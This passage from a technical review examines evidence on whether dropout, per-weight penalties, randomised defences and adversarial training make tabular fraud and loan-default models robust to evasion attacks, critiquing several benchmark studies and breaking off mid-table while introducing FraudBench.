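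Each unit applies an activation function to the sum of its inputs. Tanh maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1, and ELU works like ReLU, except that it levels off smoothly towards −1 for negative sums.

elShehaby and Matrawy report about 2,200 configurations. The choices in the table multiply to only 180 different networks, so most of the 2,200 are presumably the same networks under different attacks and budgets. That is still a large experiment, but it has fewer independent training runs than the headline number suggests.

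Dropout made a marginal difference. The five-layer network did slightly better with it, but the 95% confidence intervals with and without dropout overlapped heavily at every depth, and elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that dropout does not determine robustness.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks because the averages pool results from very different conditions. Suppose the attack success rates for networks of one depth are spread evenly between 5% and 95%, mostly because the budgets differ, and dropout lowers each rate by three points. With about 220 results with dropout and 220 without, each average would have an interval of roughly ±3.4 points, so the two intervals would overlap even though dropout had helped every time. Comparing each network with its own twin would detect a much smaller effect. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit from dropout very unlikely, but dropout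 could still lower attack success by a few percentage points. The experiment also covers only one dropout rate and does not vary weight penalties or early stopping.

Networks with more features were generally easier to attack. This agrees with the linear theory, in which an attacker who can change every feature slightly gains from each extra feature. But at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, networks with 12 features were easier to attack than networks with 30. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that with so few inputs, each one matters so much that any change affects an important input.

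A bank should be careful about removing columns in this way. In these experiments the attacker could change every column, so each removal left the attacker with fewer columns to use. A fraudster can change only a few. If the bank drops credit-bureau entries or other fields that the fraudster cannot change, the model has to rely more on the fields that the fraudster controls, and evasion may become easier.

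Intrusion data are also much easier to classify than most fraud data. With 30 or more features, every network in the study had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of at least 0.995 on unaltered traffic. When the classes are this far apart, many records are so far from the decision boundary that a small change cannot move them across it.

### Whether a shallow network beats adversarial training

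elShehaby and Matrawy go on to make a stronger claim: that a suitably simple network with no defence is more robust than a deep network with adversarial training. Their simple network has one hidden layer, 30 features and ReLU units. At ε = 0.5, fewer than 30% of attacks on it succeeded. The adversarially trained networks had four or five hidden layers and used all the features. With ReLU, more than half of the attacks on them succeeded, and with tanh or ELU nearly all did.

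This comparison changes the depth, the number of features and the training method at once. With the deep networks, the attacker can alter about four times as many columns, each by up to half a standard deviation. The comparison also lacks a simple network with adversarial training. If that network did better than the simple network without it, the right advice would be to combine the two. The outcome also depends on the size of the changes used in adversarial training, because networks trained on changes much smaller than ε = 0.5 could be expected to fail against changes of that size.

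Weak gradients are another possible explanation. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the advantage of ReLU to gradient masking. A ReLU unit with a negative input has a derivative of zero, so the attacker can't tell from the gradient that a slightly larger change would switch the unit on. They present this as a natural defence, but all three attacks in the study follow the gradient, so a query or transfer attack might still find the harmful changes that masking hides.

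Gradient masking is unlikely to fully explain why shallower networks were harder to attack. The attacks considerably lowered the confidence of the one-layer networks even where the prediction stayed the same, so the gradients were clearly of some use. Attack success also rose with depth for tanh and ELU, whose derivatives are not zero for negative inputs, so the benefit of fewer layers does not depend on ReLU.

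The confidence figures for the deep networks are harder to interpret. elShehaby and Matrawy report that confidence in the correct class hardly fell, and conclude that deep networks make mistakes with high confidence. But if a network was nearly certain of the correct class and now predicts another, its confidence in the correct class must have fallen sharply. They may have measured confidence in whichever class the network predicted.

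Submitting the records that fooled the tanh network to the ReLU network with the same depth and features would be an easy way to help check whether the simple network is as robust as it appears. Running a query attack such as HopSkipJump would be another. If either attack succeeded much more often than PGD, the PGD results would overstate the simple network's robustness. Without such tests, the study is decent evidence that depth and feature count affect robustness to dense gradient-based attacks, but it only weakly supports the idea that a bank can do without adversarial training.

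### A network with a penalty for every weight

Dropout and the usual weight penalties treat all the weights in a layer alike. Shavitt and Segal (2018), in *Regularization Learning Networks*, argue that this suits images better than tables. Many pixels have to change before a photograph shows a different object, whereas a single field in a table, such as a patient's age, can completely change a prediction. Their Regularization Learning Network (RLN) therefore learns a separate penalty for each weight, which makes it a good test case because ordinary regularisation can hardly be more fine-grained.

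The network minimises the ordinary loss plus a sum of individual penalties:

L + Σᵢ exp(λᵢ) · |wᵢ|

A large λᵢ pulls the weight wᵢ strongly towards zero. The network may have millions of these coefficients, far too many to tune by trial and error, so it learns them during training. After each update of the weights, training uses the next batch of records to check whether the penalty on each weight helped:

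λᵢ ← λᵢ + ν · η · gᵢ · rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the gradient of the penalty at the previous step, gᵢ is the gradient of the ordinary loss on the new batch, and η and ν are the learning rates for the weights and the coefficients. If a weight is positive, the penalty has just pushed it down, so rᵢ is positive. If gᵢ is also positive, a smaller weight would reduce the loss on the new records, so the penalty was useful and λᵢ rises. If gᵢ is negative, the penalty did harm and λᵢ falls. Shavitt and Segal call the loss on the new batch the counterfactual loss because it shows what the loss would have been under a different penalty.

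Without a constraint, the coefficients tend to fall until the penalties vanish. Training therefore shifts them all by the same amount after every update to keep their average at a fixed value, so a weaker penalty on one weight means stronger penalties on others. This drives uninformative weights to zero and leaves informative ones almost unpenalised.

Shavitt and Segal tested the method on health data from 2,574 people, predicting traits such as age and cholesterol mainly from their gut bacteria. An ordinary neural network explained 15% less of the variation than gradient-boosted trees, while the RLN explained only 2% less. In one RLN, 82% of the input features were no longer connected to the network. Its typical regularisation coefficient was about a ninth of the one in the comparable ordinary network (e^−6.6 against e^−4.4), and its surviving weights were about as large as that network's.

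None of this involves an attacker. A field that a borrower can state freely keeps its weight as long as it predicts default in the training data. Concentrating the weight on a few fields could even make the model easier to evade, because an attacker who controls one of them can change the score more.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, attacked an RLN trained on the Lending Club data, where a positive record is a loan default, not a fraud. They attacked only defaults that the model had identified. Their attack first follows gradients and then runs a genetic search that doesn't use them, so masked gradients alone would not protect a model. Each altered loan had to satisfy the rules of the data and stay within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from the original. Invalid records counted as failed attacks.

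With standard training, the RLN had an accuracy of 68.3% on unaltered records and 0.0% under attack. These percentages almost certainly refer to the defaults alone, because the detailed results for the same network give a recall of 0.685 and an overall accuracy of 0.641, and only the recall is close to 68.3%. So the network flagged about 68 of every 100 borrowers who defaulted when their records were unaltered, and none under attack.

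Adversarial training of the same type of network raised the figure under attack to 63.0%, with 69.5% on unaltered records. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 0.641 to 0.628, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.719 to 0.716. Both networks had an individual penalty on every weight, so the protection came from the adversarial training. The penalties alone were far from enough, and without an otherwise identical network that lacked them, it is unclear whether they helped slightly or did harm.

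Another result in the same benchmark looks more favourable to regularisation. Simonetto and colleagues also class the stochastic gates network (STG) as a regularisation method. It penalises the number of features in use and learns to ignore the rest. With standard training, it still caught 53.6% of defaults under attack. This may be because it ignored some of the fields that a borrower can change, which left the attacker fewer fields to manipulate. If so, its robustness was luck, because the penalty does not distinguish fields that the borrower fills in from fields that the lender looks up. A lender could get the same effect deliberately by removing or capping the fields that a borrower can change.

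### Image experiments in which dropout helped

Some image experiments do find a benefit from dropout. *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports an experiment that trained 100 small networks on handwritten digits at each of several dropout rates, stopping each network when it reached 96% accuracy. It then attacked them with FGSM at seven budgets between 0 and 0.3 and averaged their accuracy over the budgets. Networks with a dropout rate of 0.05 were slightly more robust than networks without dropout. At higher rates robustness declined, eventually falling below that of networks without dropout.

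The abstract says the findings confirm that dropout can increase resistance to attack, but the results section calls its usefulness "quite limited", which seems the fairer description. Each network had a single hidden layer of 20 units, so a dropout rate of 0.05 switches off one unit at a time on average. The gap between training and test accuracy was at most about one percentage point at any dropout rate. Dropout therefore had little overfitting to prevent, and the small gain probably had another cause.

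The stopping rule may also have affected the results. A network with heavy dropout usually needs longer to reach 96%, and its weights may grow larger in that time, so longer training could partly explain the decline at high dropout rates. Weak gradients could account for some of the differences here too, because the only attack was FGSM and the network used tanh and sigmoid units, which flatten out for large inputs.

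The study suggests that dropout does so little because it increases smearing, the extent to which each hidden unit contributes to recognising several digits at once. Networks with more smearing were easier to fool, and dropout increased smearing over a wide range of rates. This increase makes sense, since a network that may lose any unit has to spread each task over many of them. However, these are correlations in very small networks and can't be assumed to carry over directly to a fraud model.

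The study cites two earlier papers in support, but both tested something different. One combines dropout with adversarial training, as its title shows, so it provides little evidence about dropout alone. The other is about dropout that stays on after training.

Results on handwritten digits may not hold even for other images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) found that digits have somewhat different security properties from small colour photographs, and cautioned against testing a defence on digits alone. Transactions differ from digits much more than photographs do, so results on digits are even less likely to apply to fraud detection.

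Other papers call a regulariser robust because the model stays accurate under random noise. In *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*, Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022) added noise to small pictures of clothing and compared networks trained with dropout, an L2 penalty and their own method, which feeds random numbers into the network through trainable weights. Their method withstood the noise best. This result is relevant to blurred pictures or faulty data entry, but it means very little for evasion, because random changes to many features mostly cancel out while an attacker's changes add up.

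### Dropout at decision time

Defensive dropout randomly switches off units both during training and when the model makes decisions, so each record passes through a slightly different network. An attacker who computes a gradient gets the gradient of one such network, but the altered record has to fool another. *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* cites *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018) as evidence that the method weakens FGSM.

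The method does make a simple attack less effective. The linear fraud model from the theory section has weights of 1.2, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4. If the bank deletes each feature with probability 0.5 when it scores a payment, the gradient for a deleted feature is zero, so FGSM doesn't change that feature. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who uses a single gradient then lowers the fraud's average log-odds by 0.15 instead of the full 0.30.

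The remedy is to compute several gradients with different random deletions and average them:

∇ₓ E[L] ≈ (1/k) · Σⱼ ∇ₓL(θ, x, y, sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the j-th random pattern of deletions and k is the number of patterns. With k = 10, the attacker overlooks a feature only if all ten patterns deleted it, which happens about one time in a thousand, so the attack is practically back at 0.30. In a deep network, gradients from different patterns can point in different directions, and averaging them gives a change that works against most of the patterns. Researchers call this technique expectation over transformation.

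An evaluator who doesn't average the gradient over repeated runs of the model mainly measures how noisy the gradient is. A fair test has to include this averaging, because it is trivial extra work for an attacker with white-box access, who can run the model as often as they like.

When researchers ran this test, the apparent protection largely disappeared. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye and colleagues, examined stochastic activation pruning, a close relative of defensive dropout that switches off units at random but tends to spare the most active ones. An attack that averaged over ten random draws reduced its accuracy on small colour photographs to zero at a budget of 0.031. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* later circumvented other randomised defences, including one that deletes random pixels and reconstructs them. Simonetto and colleagues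 claim that every defence except adversarial training has failed against attackers who know about it, and they limit their benchmark accordingly. That claim is too broad, but the record of randomised defences gives it some support.

Randomness has a further drawback in fraud detection, because a fraudster can try again. Suppose the example fraud has a value of 1 in all four features and scores 0.25 without dropout, and the bank blocks payments above 0.20. With random deletion at decision time, nine of the sixteen possible patterns put the score above the threshold and seven put it below. The bank now lets the unaltered fraud through 44% of the time, and a fraudster who submits it three times has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once. Deleting half of only four features is an extreme case, and the scores of a large network would vary much less. But the problem affects any payment close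 to the threshold, including legitimate ones, which the bank would sometimes block and sometimes accept for no reason it could give the customer.

The bank could make the scores more consistent by averaging over many dropout patterns for each payment. But the more patterns it uses, the closer the model comes to a fixed one, which the attacker can approximate by averaging in the same way.

### What this means for fraud models

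*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) mentions fraud detection in its abstract but reports results on credit-default data. Its undefended baseline has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.3. Baviskar kept the version that did best on validation data, which has much the same effect as early stopping, so the baseline already had two kinds of ordinary regularisation.

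The network trained with dropout was still vulnerable. PGD with ε = 0.05 reduced the area under the ROC curve from 0.735 to 0.658. At ε = 0.10 the area was about 0.56, not far above the 0.5 of a random ranking. Adding random noise during training gave some protection, though consistently less than adversarial training. Baviskar did not train the same network without dropout, so the effect of dropout is unknown.

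For fraud, the claim that dropout does not protect a model is based on theory, experiments with intrusion and loan data, and undefended baselines that already used dropout. This evidence is enough to conclude that a bank should not count dropout as a defence, but not that dropout has no effect at all. Weight penalties have had even less direct testing. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, stronger weight decay made a neural network more robust to attack, but the network's task was to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s.

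A researcher could easily test the effect of dropout and weight decay on robustness directly, by training one network architecture on the IEEE-CIS payments with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and again with several strengths of weight decay, using the same set of random seeds for each setting. The researcher would then attack every network directly with PGD, using the same budget and changing only mutable features, and run a query attack to check for masked gradients. Comparing the robust PR-AUC of networks with the same seed would reveal even a small effect. The comparison should also include an adversarially trained network, because a two-point gain from dropout would be close to the benefit of adversarial training if that adds three points, but small beside it if it adds forty.

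## Experiments with adversarial training on public financial data

Adversarial training has produced very different results on public financial data. In one experiment, it raised the share of loan defaults a network caught under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%. A second network, trained the same way on the same data, stopped flagging defaults altogether. Most of these experiments concern loan default, not fraud, and some of the best scores come from tests that do not measure robustness.

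### The Lending Club grid

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, compared several training attacks with several test attacks on a set of 396,030 Lending Club loans. They used a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers of 150 units, and a transformer, which uses attention to weigh the fields of a record against each other. The neural network already had dropout, early stopping and batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers. Any gain this network shows from adversarial training is therefore in addition to the effect of ordinary regularisation.

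They trained six versions of each model. They trained one only on unaltered loans. For each of the other five, they altered 20% of the training data using FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, salt-and-pepper noise or a mixture of these. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that takes a record across the decision boundary, so it has no fixed limit on the size of the change. Salt-and-pepper noise does not use the gradient and resets some values to the lowest or highest in the data.

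The attacks could change only fields that an applicant could plausibly manipulate. For the gradient-based attacks, these were annual income, the ratio of debt to income, the balance on revolving credit such as credit cards, and the share of that credit in use. The noise could also swap the loan's purpose and the postcode. This is more realistic than changing every column, though a lender would normally take the two credit-card figures from the borrower's credit file. The restriction made the attacks much weaker. In a preliminary test with ε = 0.1 and no protected fields, FGSM lowered the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) to 0.78 and PGD to 0.74. With only four fields to change, neither attack brought the neural network below 0.87.

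These are the ROC AUCs of the neural network, with one row for each training set and one column for each test set:

| Training data | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| With FGSM | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.891 | 0.852 |
| With PGD | 0.895 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.895 | 0.854 |
| With DeepFool | 0.900 | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.901 | 0.853 |
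| With salt-and-pepper | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| With a mixture | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.867 |

Training on FGSM or PGD raised the scores under both attacks by about eight points but did not help against salt-and-pepper noise. Training on the noise helped against it but slightly lowered the scores under the gradient-based attacks. Training on the mixture did reasonably well in every column, and Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend it for lenders who do not know which attack to expect.

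The budget of ε = 0.1 was larger than it looks. The study rescaled each continuous field to run from 0 to 1, so ε is a tenth of the field's range. The highest income in the raw data is about 8.7 million dollars, which would make ε about 870,000 dollars. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before rescaling, which must have reduced that figure. But even if the highest remaining income were 250,000 dollars, the attack would move a borrower's income by 25,000 dollars, when the median income is 64,000 dollars.

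The scores on unaltered loans are also suspiciously high. All three models reached a ROC AUC of about 0.90, whereas Simonetto and colleagues' best model on their version of the Lending Club data, an XGBoost model, reached 0.723. They warn that many prepared versions of these data leak information about the outcome, which makes prediction trivial. The two studies selected different loans and fields, so a leak is only one possible explanation. A leak would also make the undefended models look more robust, because an attacker who cannot change the leaking field cannot hide the default.

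### Why the attacked scores are higher than the clean ones

Every model trained on FGSM or PGD did better on loans altered by those attacks than on unaltered loans. For example, the transformer trained on FGSM had a ROC AUC of 0.980 under FGSM and 0.901 without it. The strongest permitted attack can never improve a model's results, because an attacker can always choose to change nothing.

Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the mutable fields by a fixed amount, and that the model learns to recognise this shift, which makes altered defaults easier to separate. They nevertheless count the higher scores as robustness. The recall figures suggest why the shift was so easy to use:

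| Model | Training data | Defaults caught, unaltered | Defaults caught, FGSM | Repaid loans accepted, unaltered | Repaid loans accepted, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Unaltered only | 75.8% | 65.0% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Logistic regression | With FGSM | 71.0% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Neural network | Unaltered only | 77.3% | 69.8% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Neural network | With FGSM | 68.4% | 84.7% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
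| Transformer | Unaltered only | 75.9% | 65.6% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Transformer | With FGSM | 68.4% | 94.4% | 88.6% | 88.6% |

The attack changed how many defaults each model caught but not how the models classified repaid loans. PGD and DeepFool show the same pattern. The test sets contained about 50,000 repaid loans on average, and if the attacks had altered them, at least some borderline cases would almost certainly have been classified differently. The attacks therefore probably altered only the records of borrowers who defaulted. This is an inference from the results, but it fits the study's stated aim of pushing defaults towards the "fully paid" class. It would mean that every altered loan in the training data was a default, so a model could learn to identify defaults from the alteration itself.

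Salt-and-pepper noise, by contrast, clearly altered loans in both classes, since the undefended neural network accepted 82.5% of repaid loans without the noise and 79.5% with it. The presence of noise therefore did not show which class a loan belonged to, and no version of any model scored higher on noisy loans than on unaltered ones.

A model that has only learned to recognise a shift is still easy to attack. Suppose an attack changes the fields of every default by the same amounts, and a linear model has been trained to lower the log-odds of repayment by 1.0 in response. The estimated repayment probability of a default then drops from 0.60 to about 0.36, and the lender catches it. But an attacker who knows the new model can change the same fields by the same amounts in the opposite direction, which raises the probability from 0.60 to about 0.80.

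The grid did not include such an attacker. A change computed on a linear model to make a loan look repaid can only raise that model's log-odds of repayment, so the model can't catch more defaults after the attack than before. The logistic regression trained on FGSM caught 71.0% of unaltered defaults and 86.8% of altered ones, so the altered loans almost certainly came from an attack on a different model, probably the undefended one. If so, the study measured how well an attack on one model transfers to another, not how well the defended model resists attacks computed on it.

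The close match between the FGSM and PGD results is also less informative than it looks. Niewzwaag and colleagues interpret it as robustness that transfers from one attack to the other. In a logistic regression, however, FGSM already makes the worst permitted change, and PGD's 40 steps of 0.01 are more than enough to reach the same altered loans. The logistic regression results therefore agree to three decimal places in every row, and the transformer results nearly always do.

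DeepFool does not shift fields by a fixed amount, so Niewzwaag and colleagues argue that the smaller gains from training on it show that the decision boundary was really strengthened. That may be partly true, but DeepFool stops just after a record crosses the boundary of the model under attack. If the attack targeted the undefended model, another model could catch many of the altered defaults simply because its boundary lies in a slightly different place. The logistic regression trained on FGSM caught more defaults after DeepFool than before it (74.5% against 71.0%), so these loans, too, were probably altered by attacking another model.

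Adversarial training also made the neural network miss more defaults. When it trained on FGSM examples, its accuracy on unaltered loans rose from 81.5% to 84.8%, mostly because it flagged fewer borrowers, but it missed about 1,100 more of the roughly 12,300 defaults. Its ROC AUC hardly changed, so the lender could catch most of these defaults by lowering the threshold, but it would then refuse more borrowers who would have repaid. The artefact may also have contributed, since a model that has learned to associate many defaults with the mark of an attack will tend to classify a default without that mark as a good loan.

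Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the whole experiment on loans from Prosper, another lending platform, and found the same broad pattern. The undefended neural network fell from 0.698 to 0.588 under FGSM, and the version trained on FGSM scored 0.811 under attack and 0.705 without it. The repetition used the same attacks and training procedure, so it cannot rule out the artefact, and the eleven-point gap between the trained network's attacked and clean scores suggests that the artefact is present there too. The other two models scored only about one point higher under FGSM than on clean data.

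### Separating robustness from recognition

The most important test is to attack each defended model using its own gradients. If the transformer had become robust, its ROC AUC under this attack would stay close to, but no higher than, 0.901. If it had only learned to recognise the old shift, the new attack would avoid that shift, and the score might fall as far as the undefended model's, or further.

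In a second test, the researcher applies the same alterations to repaid loans and counts how many the model still accepts. A model that treats the alterations as a sign of default would start refusing borrowers who repaid. This test would also be more realistic, because many people who overstate their income go on to repay.

The researcher could also vary the size of the shift. A robust model should perform at least as well with ε = 0.05 as with ε = 0.1, whereas a model that has learned to detect one particular shift may miss a smaller one. Altering loans of both classes in the same direction during training could prevent the problem, because the alteration would no longer separate the classes.

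Until someone runs such tests, the grid is good evidence that the undefended models are moderately vulnerable when four fields can change, but very weak evidence about how much adversarial training protects them. The artefact does not affect the results on salt-and-pepper noise, which is random corruption rather than an attack. On that noise, mixed training raised the ROC AUC by about one point for the neural network and the transformer and lowered it slightly for the logistic regression.

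### An attack that keeps the loan records valid

The attack in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) avoids both weaknesses of the grid because it targets the defended model directly and requires each altered record to obey the rules of its domain. *Tabular Bench* used the same attack, which defeated the Regularization Learning Network when that network had only ordinary training.

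There are four kinds of rule. Some fields are immutable, including the 19 that Lending Club controls. Every field has a permitted minimum and maximum, and a type such as whole number or category. Equations and inequalities, such as the formula for the monthly instalment, link fields.

The first stage of the attack is a form of PGD with a modified objective:

L′(x) = L(x, y) − Σᵢ penalty(x, ωᵢ)

Each ωᵢ is a rule. The penalty is zero if the record satisfies the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. For example, if the rule is that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts, the penalty could be the number of open accounts above the total. Raising L′ therefore moves the record towards a wrong decision while reducing rule violations.

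After each step and its projection, a repair recalculates any field that an equation determines. If the attack has changed the loan amount, for example, the repair recalculates the instalment from its formula. The attack starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, because a single start can leave it stuck among invalid records. It begins with large steps and halves them when the loss stops improving.

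If this stage fails, the attack switches to a slower genetic search that needs no gradients. The search combines and mutates a population of altered records over 100 generations, favouring those that fool the model, stay close to the original and break few rules.

An earlier gradient attack with the same penalties, but no repair step and a fixed schedule of step sizes, did not lower the share of defaults caught by any of five undefended networks on the Lending Club data. The improved gradient stage alone cut the share caught by TabTransformer, a network that uses attention on the categorical fields, from 69.5% to 27.1%, and the full attack cut it to 7.9%. A lender who tested only with the earlier attack would have concluded that all five networks were robust without any defence.

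Ignoring the rules can also make a model look safer than it is, because the attack may be wasted on records that the lender's system would reject. For models with standard training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation in *Tabular Bench* between robustness to attacks that ignored the rules and robustness to attacks that obeyed them.

### What adversarial training achieved against it

Simonetto and colleagues trained the networks on records altered by PGD, then ran the full attack on each network. The table leaves out the Regularization Learning Network, which gained 63 points. Percentages show the share of defaults caught, and ROC AUCs are measured on unaltered loans.

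| Network | Standard training: unaltered | Standard: attacked | Adversarial training: unaltered | Adversarial: attacked | ROC AUC, standard → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% | 0.717 → 0.711 |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% | 0.714 → 0.713 |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% | 0.709 → 0.679 |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.722 → 0.656 |

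The TabTransformer result is the best evidence in this section that adversarial training can protect a model on financial data. The attack was designed with knowledge of the defended network and kept the loans valid, yet the network still caught 95% of the defaults it caught without an attack. As expected, no score under attack exceeds the corresponding clean score.

The precision and recall reported in *Tabular Bench* imply that the defended TabTransformer flagged about 45% of repaid loans, up from about 38% without the defence. The table does not show this increase because its percentages cover only defaults. Flagging more loans makes any model harder to evade, but seven more percentage points of false alarms cannot plausibly explain a gain of 62 points under attack.

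In other cases, false alarms explain nearly all of the apparent gain in robustness. One version of TabNet, a network that chooses which fields to use in a series of steps, combined adversarial training with synthetic loans from the GOGGLE generator and flagged every borrower. Such a model would be perfectly robust by the benchmark's measure, since no alteration can get a loan past it. On a dataset of phishing web addresses, adversarial training of TabNet raised the share of malicious addresses caught under attack from 11.0% to 91.8%, but overall accuracy on unaltered addresses fell from 94.6% to 70.0% because the model also flagged most of the legitimate ones.

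The failures of STG and TabNet on the loan data are also partly a threshold problem. After adversarial training, TabNet flagged no loans, but its ROC AUC was 0.656, so it still ranked defaults above repaid loans more often than not. STG caught only about a sixth of defaults but kept a ROC AUC of 0.679. Adversarial training seems to have pushed most scores below the threshold. A lender would choose a new threshold before using either model, and the comparison would be fairer if the researchers had done the same. Both networks lost some of their ability to rank loans, but recall at the old threshold exaggerates the damage. Robust PR-AUC would have avoided this problem because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

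VIME, a network that first learns to fill in missing values and then to predict default, failed differently. Adversarial training left its ROC AUC almost unchanged but gave very little protection. The PGD attack used in training may have been too weak, teaching VIME to withstand PGD but not a stronger search. Attacking the trained network with PGD alone would help to check this, because VIME should score far above 10.4% if the explanation is right. The architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adversarial training raised VIME's figure under attack from 40.8% to 94.0% on network traffic from infected computers and from 49.5% to 69.8% on the phishing addresses.

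Robustness figures also depend on how long the attack searches. On the network-traffic data, two undefended networks caught 94.0% and 40.8% of malicious connections when the genetic search ran for 100 generations, but both rates fell to zero at 1,000 generations. The TabTransformer's 70.3% is therefore an upper limit on its robustness within the chosen distance, and a longer search might lower it.

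Simonetto and colleagues also combined adversarial training with synthetic records, doubling each training batch with artificial examples. Some came from trained generators, while the simplest method, Cutmix, took half of the fields from one real record and half from another in the same class. No method was best everywhere, but Cutmix gave the most robust model in 7 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset they compared. However, a TabTransformer trained adversarially with synthetic loans from a generator called CTGAN flagged about 60% of all borrowers to catch 80.3% of unaltered defaults.

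### Keeping the score the same instead of keeping it right

The standard form of adversarial training asks the model to classify altered records correctly. TRADES, a variant that Zhang and colleagues introduced for images in 2019, asks for the correct answer only on the unaltered record and requires the altered one to receive nearly the same score:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ ∈ S of D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

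The function f gives the model's predicted probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The first term rewards accuracy on ordinary records. The second penalises the largest change in the prediction that an attacker can cause, and β sets its weight. A bank can lower β if accuracy on ordinary records falls too far, an option the standard formula lacks.

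The second term does not use the true label, so it penalises upward and downward changes alike. This helps when an alteration might give away the class. Suppose a model has learned to spot altered defaults, and raises the estimated probability of default from 0.30 to 0.70 when it detects the usual shift. Standard adversarial training rewards this because the loan is a default. TRADES adds a penalty of 0.34β, compared with only 0.008β for an attack that lowers a score from 0.25 to 0.198. Training with TRADES would therefore strongly discourage the behaviour that the models in the Lending Club grid appear to have learned.

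The method also has a drawback for fraud detection. When the second term is applied to every record, much of its effect is to keep the scores of legitimate payments stable, although an attacker has no reason to make these look fraudulent. A bank could apply the term only to frauds, or penalise only downward changes in their scores. The second option would remove the protection against learning the mark, because the model would again face no penalty for recognising an altered fraud.

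### Measuring the benefit in money

Recall and ROC AUC do not depend on loan size, so missing a default on a 1,000-dollar loan lowers them as much as missing one on a 30,000-dollar loan. Baviskar tried to measure the effect of attacks and defences in financial terms, using the credit-default network with dropout that lost about 10% of its ROC AUC under PGD. The defended version was trained at every step on records that PGD had altered by up to 0.05 standard deviations. According to Baviskar, adversarial training recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, raised the ROC AUC on unaltered data and reduced the expected loss, but made the predicted probabilities slightly less accurate.

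The expected loss on a loan is the probability of default times the amount outstanding times the share of that amount lost in a default. Baviskar reports that the attack raised the expected loss for the whole portfolio by about 5%. However, the attack was untargeted, meaning it pushed every prediction towards the wrong answer. This makes borrowers who would repay look riskier, and they outnumber defaulters. If the calculation used the model's probabilities on the attacked records, much of the increase may come from these borrowers.

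Expected loss can be a misleading measure of a defence's benefit. In a simple example, 100 borrowers each owe 10,000 dollars, a default costs 60% of the loan, and the average estimated probability of default is 20%, so the expected loss is 120,000 dollars. If an untargeted attack raises the estimate by three points for 80 repayers and lowers it by three points for 20 defaulters, the expected loss rises to 130,800 dollars. If only the defaulters alter their applications, it falls to 116,400 dollars. The expected loss is lower in the second case, even though that is when applicants are deceiving the lender. A useful measure would count the money actually lost on loans that the model approved.

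Baviskar also found that explanations of a model's decisions often changed before its ROC AUC fell, and suggests using these changes as an early warning of manipulation. The explanations were SHAP values, which divide a score among the fields that contributed to it. This proposal has a similar difficulty, because Baviskar compared the explanations for a record before and after the attack, and a lender receives only the altered version. The lender could still watch for shifts in explanations across many applications, though a few manipulated ones would be hard to detect among them.

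### Sequences of transactions

When a model reads a customer's whole history, an attacker can add payments without changing earlier ones. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) studied networks that process a sequence of merchant categories and amounts. They focused particularly on adding transactions at the end of the sequence, and their attacks did not need access to the target model. A couple of generated transactions were enough to fool a network.

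They improved robustness with adversarial training and with a separate detector that learned to tell altered sequences from genuine ones. The detector is designed to detect traces of the attack, which the Lending Club models seem to have done by accident. This is a legitimate defence, and a bank can add it without retraining its main model. It has the same weakness, though, because an attacker who knows about the detector can choose transactions that fool both it and the main model.

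## Input checks, adversarial training and ensembles compared in FraudBench

The experiments so far each used a different attack, and few compared adversarial training with other defences a bank might choose. FraudBench, a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, tests adversarial training, an input check and an ensemble on the same four datasets. Unlike TabularBench, it includes payment fraud and a tree model. It also varies how closely the attack must follow the rules of the data, which sometimes affects the results more than any of the defences does.

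### Four versions of the same attack

The benchmark uses CCFD, IEEE-CIS, Sparkov and the Lending Club data (LCLD), where positive records are again loan defaults, not frauds. Zeng and colleagues sampled a tenth of each dataset, keeping the share of positives the same, and split the sample into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers, an XGBoost model, and an ensemble of these two and a logistic regression. They ran the main experiments with three random seeds.

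Their main attack is CAPGD, the gradient stage of the attack that Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy developed for tabular data. It takes ten steps and can move each column by up to ε = 0.1. Zeng and colleagues ran it under four protocols:

| Protocol | Rules of the data | Fields the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| A | The attack ignores them | All |
| B | The attack ignores them, and a filter removes invalid records afterwards | All |
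| C1 | The attack repairs the record after every step | All |
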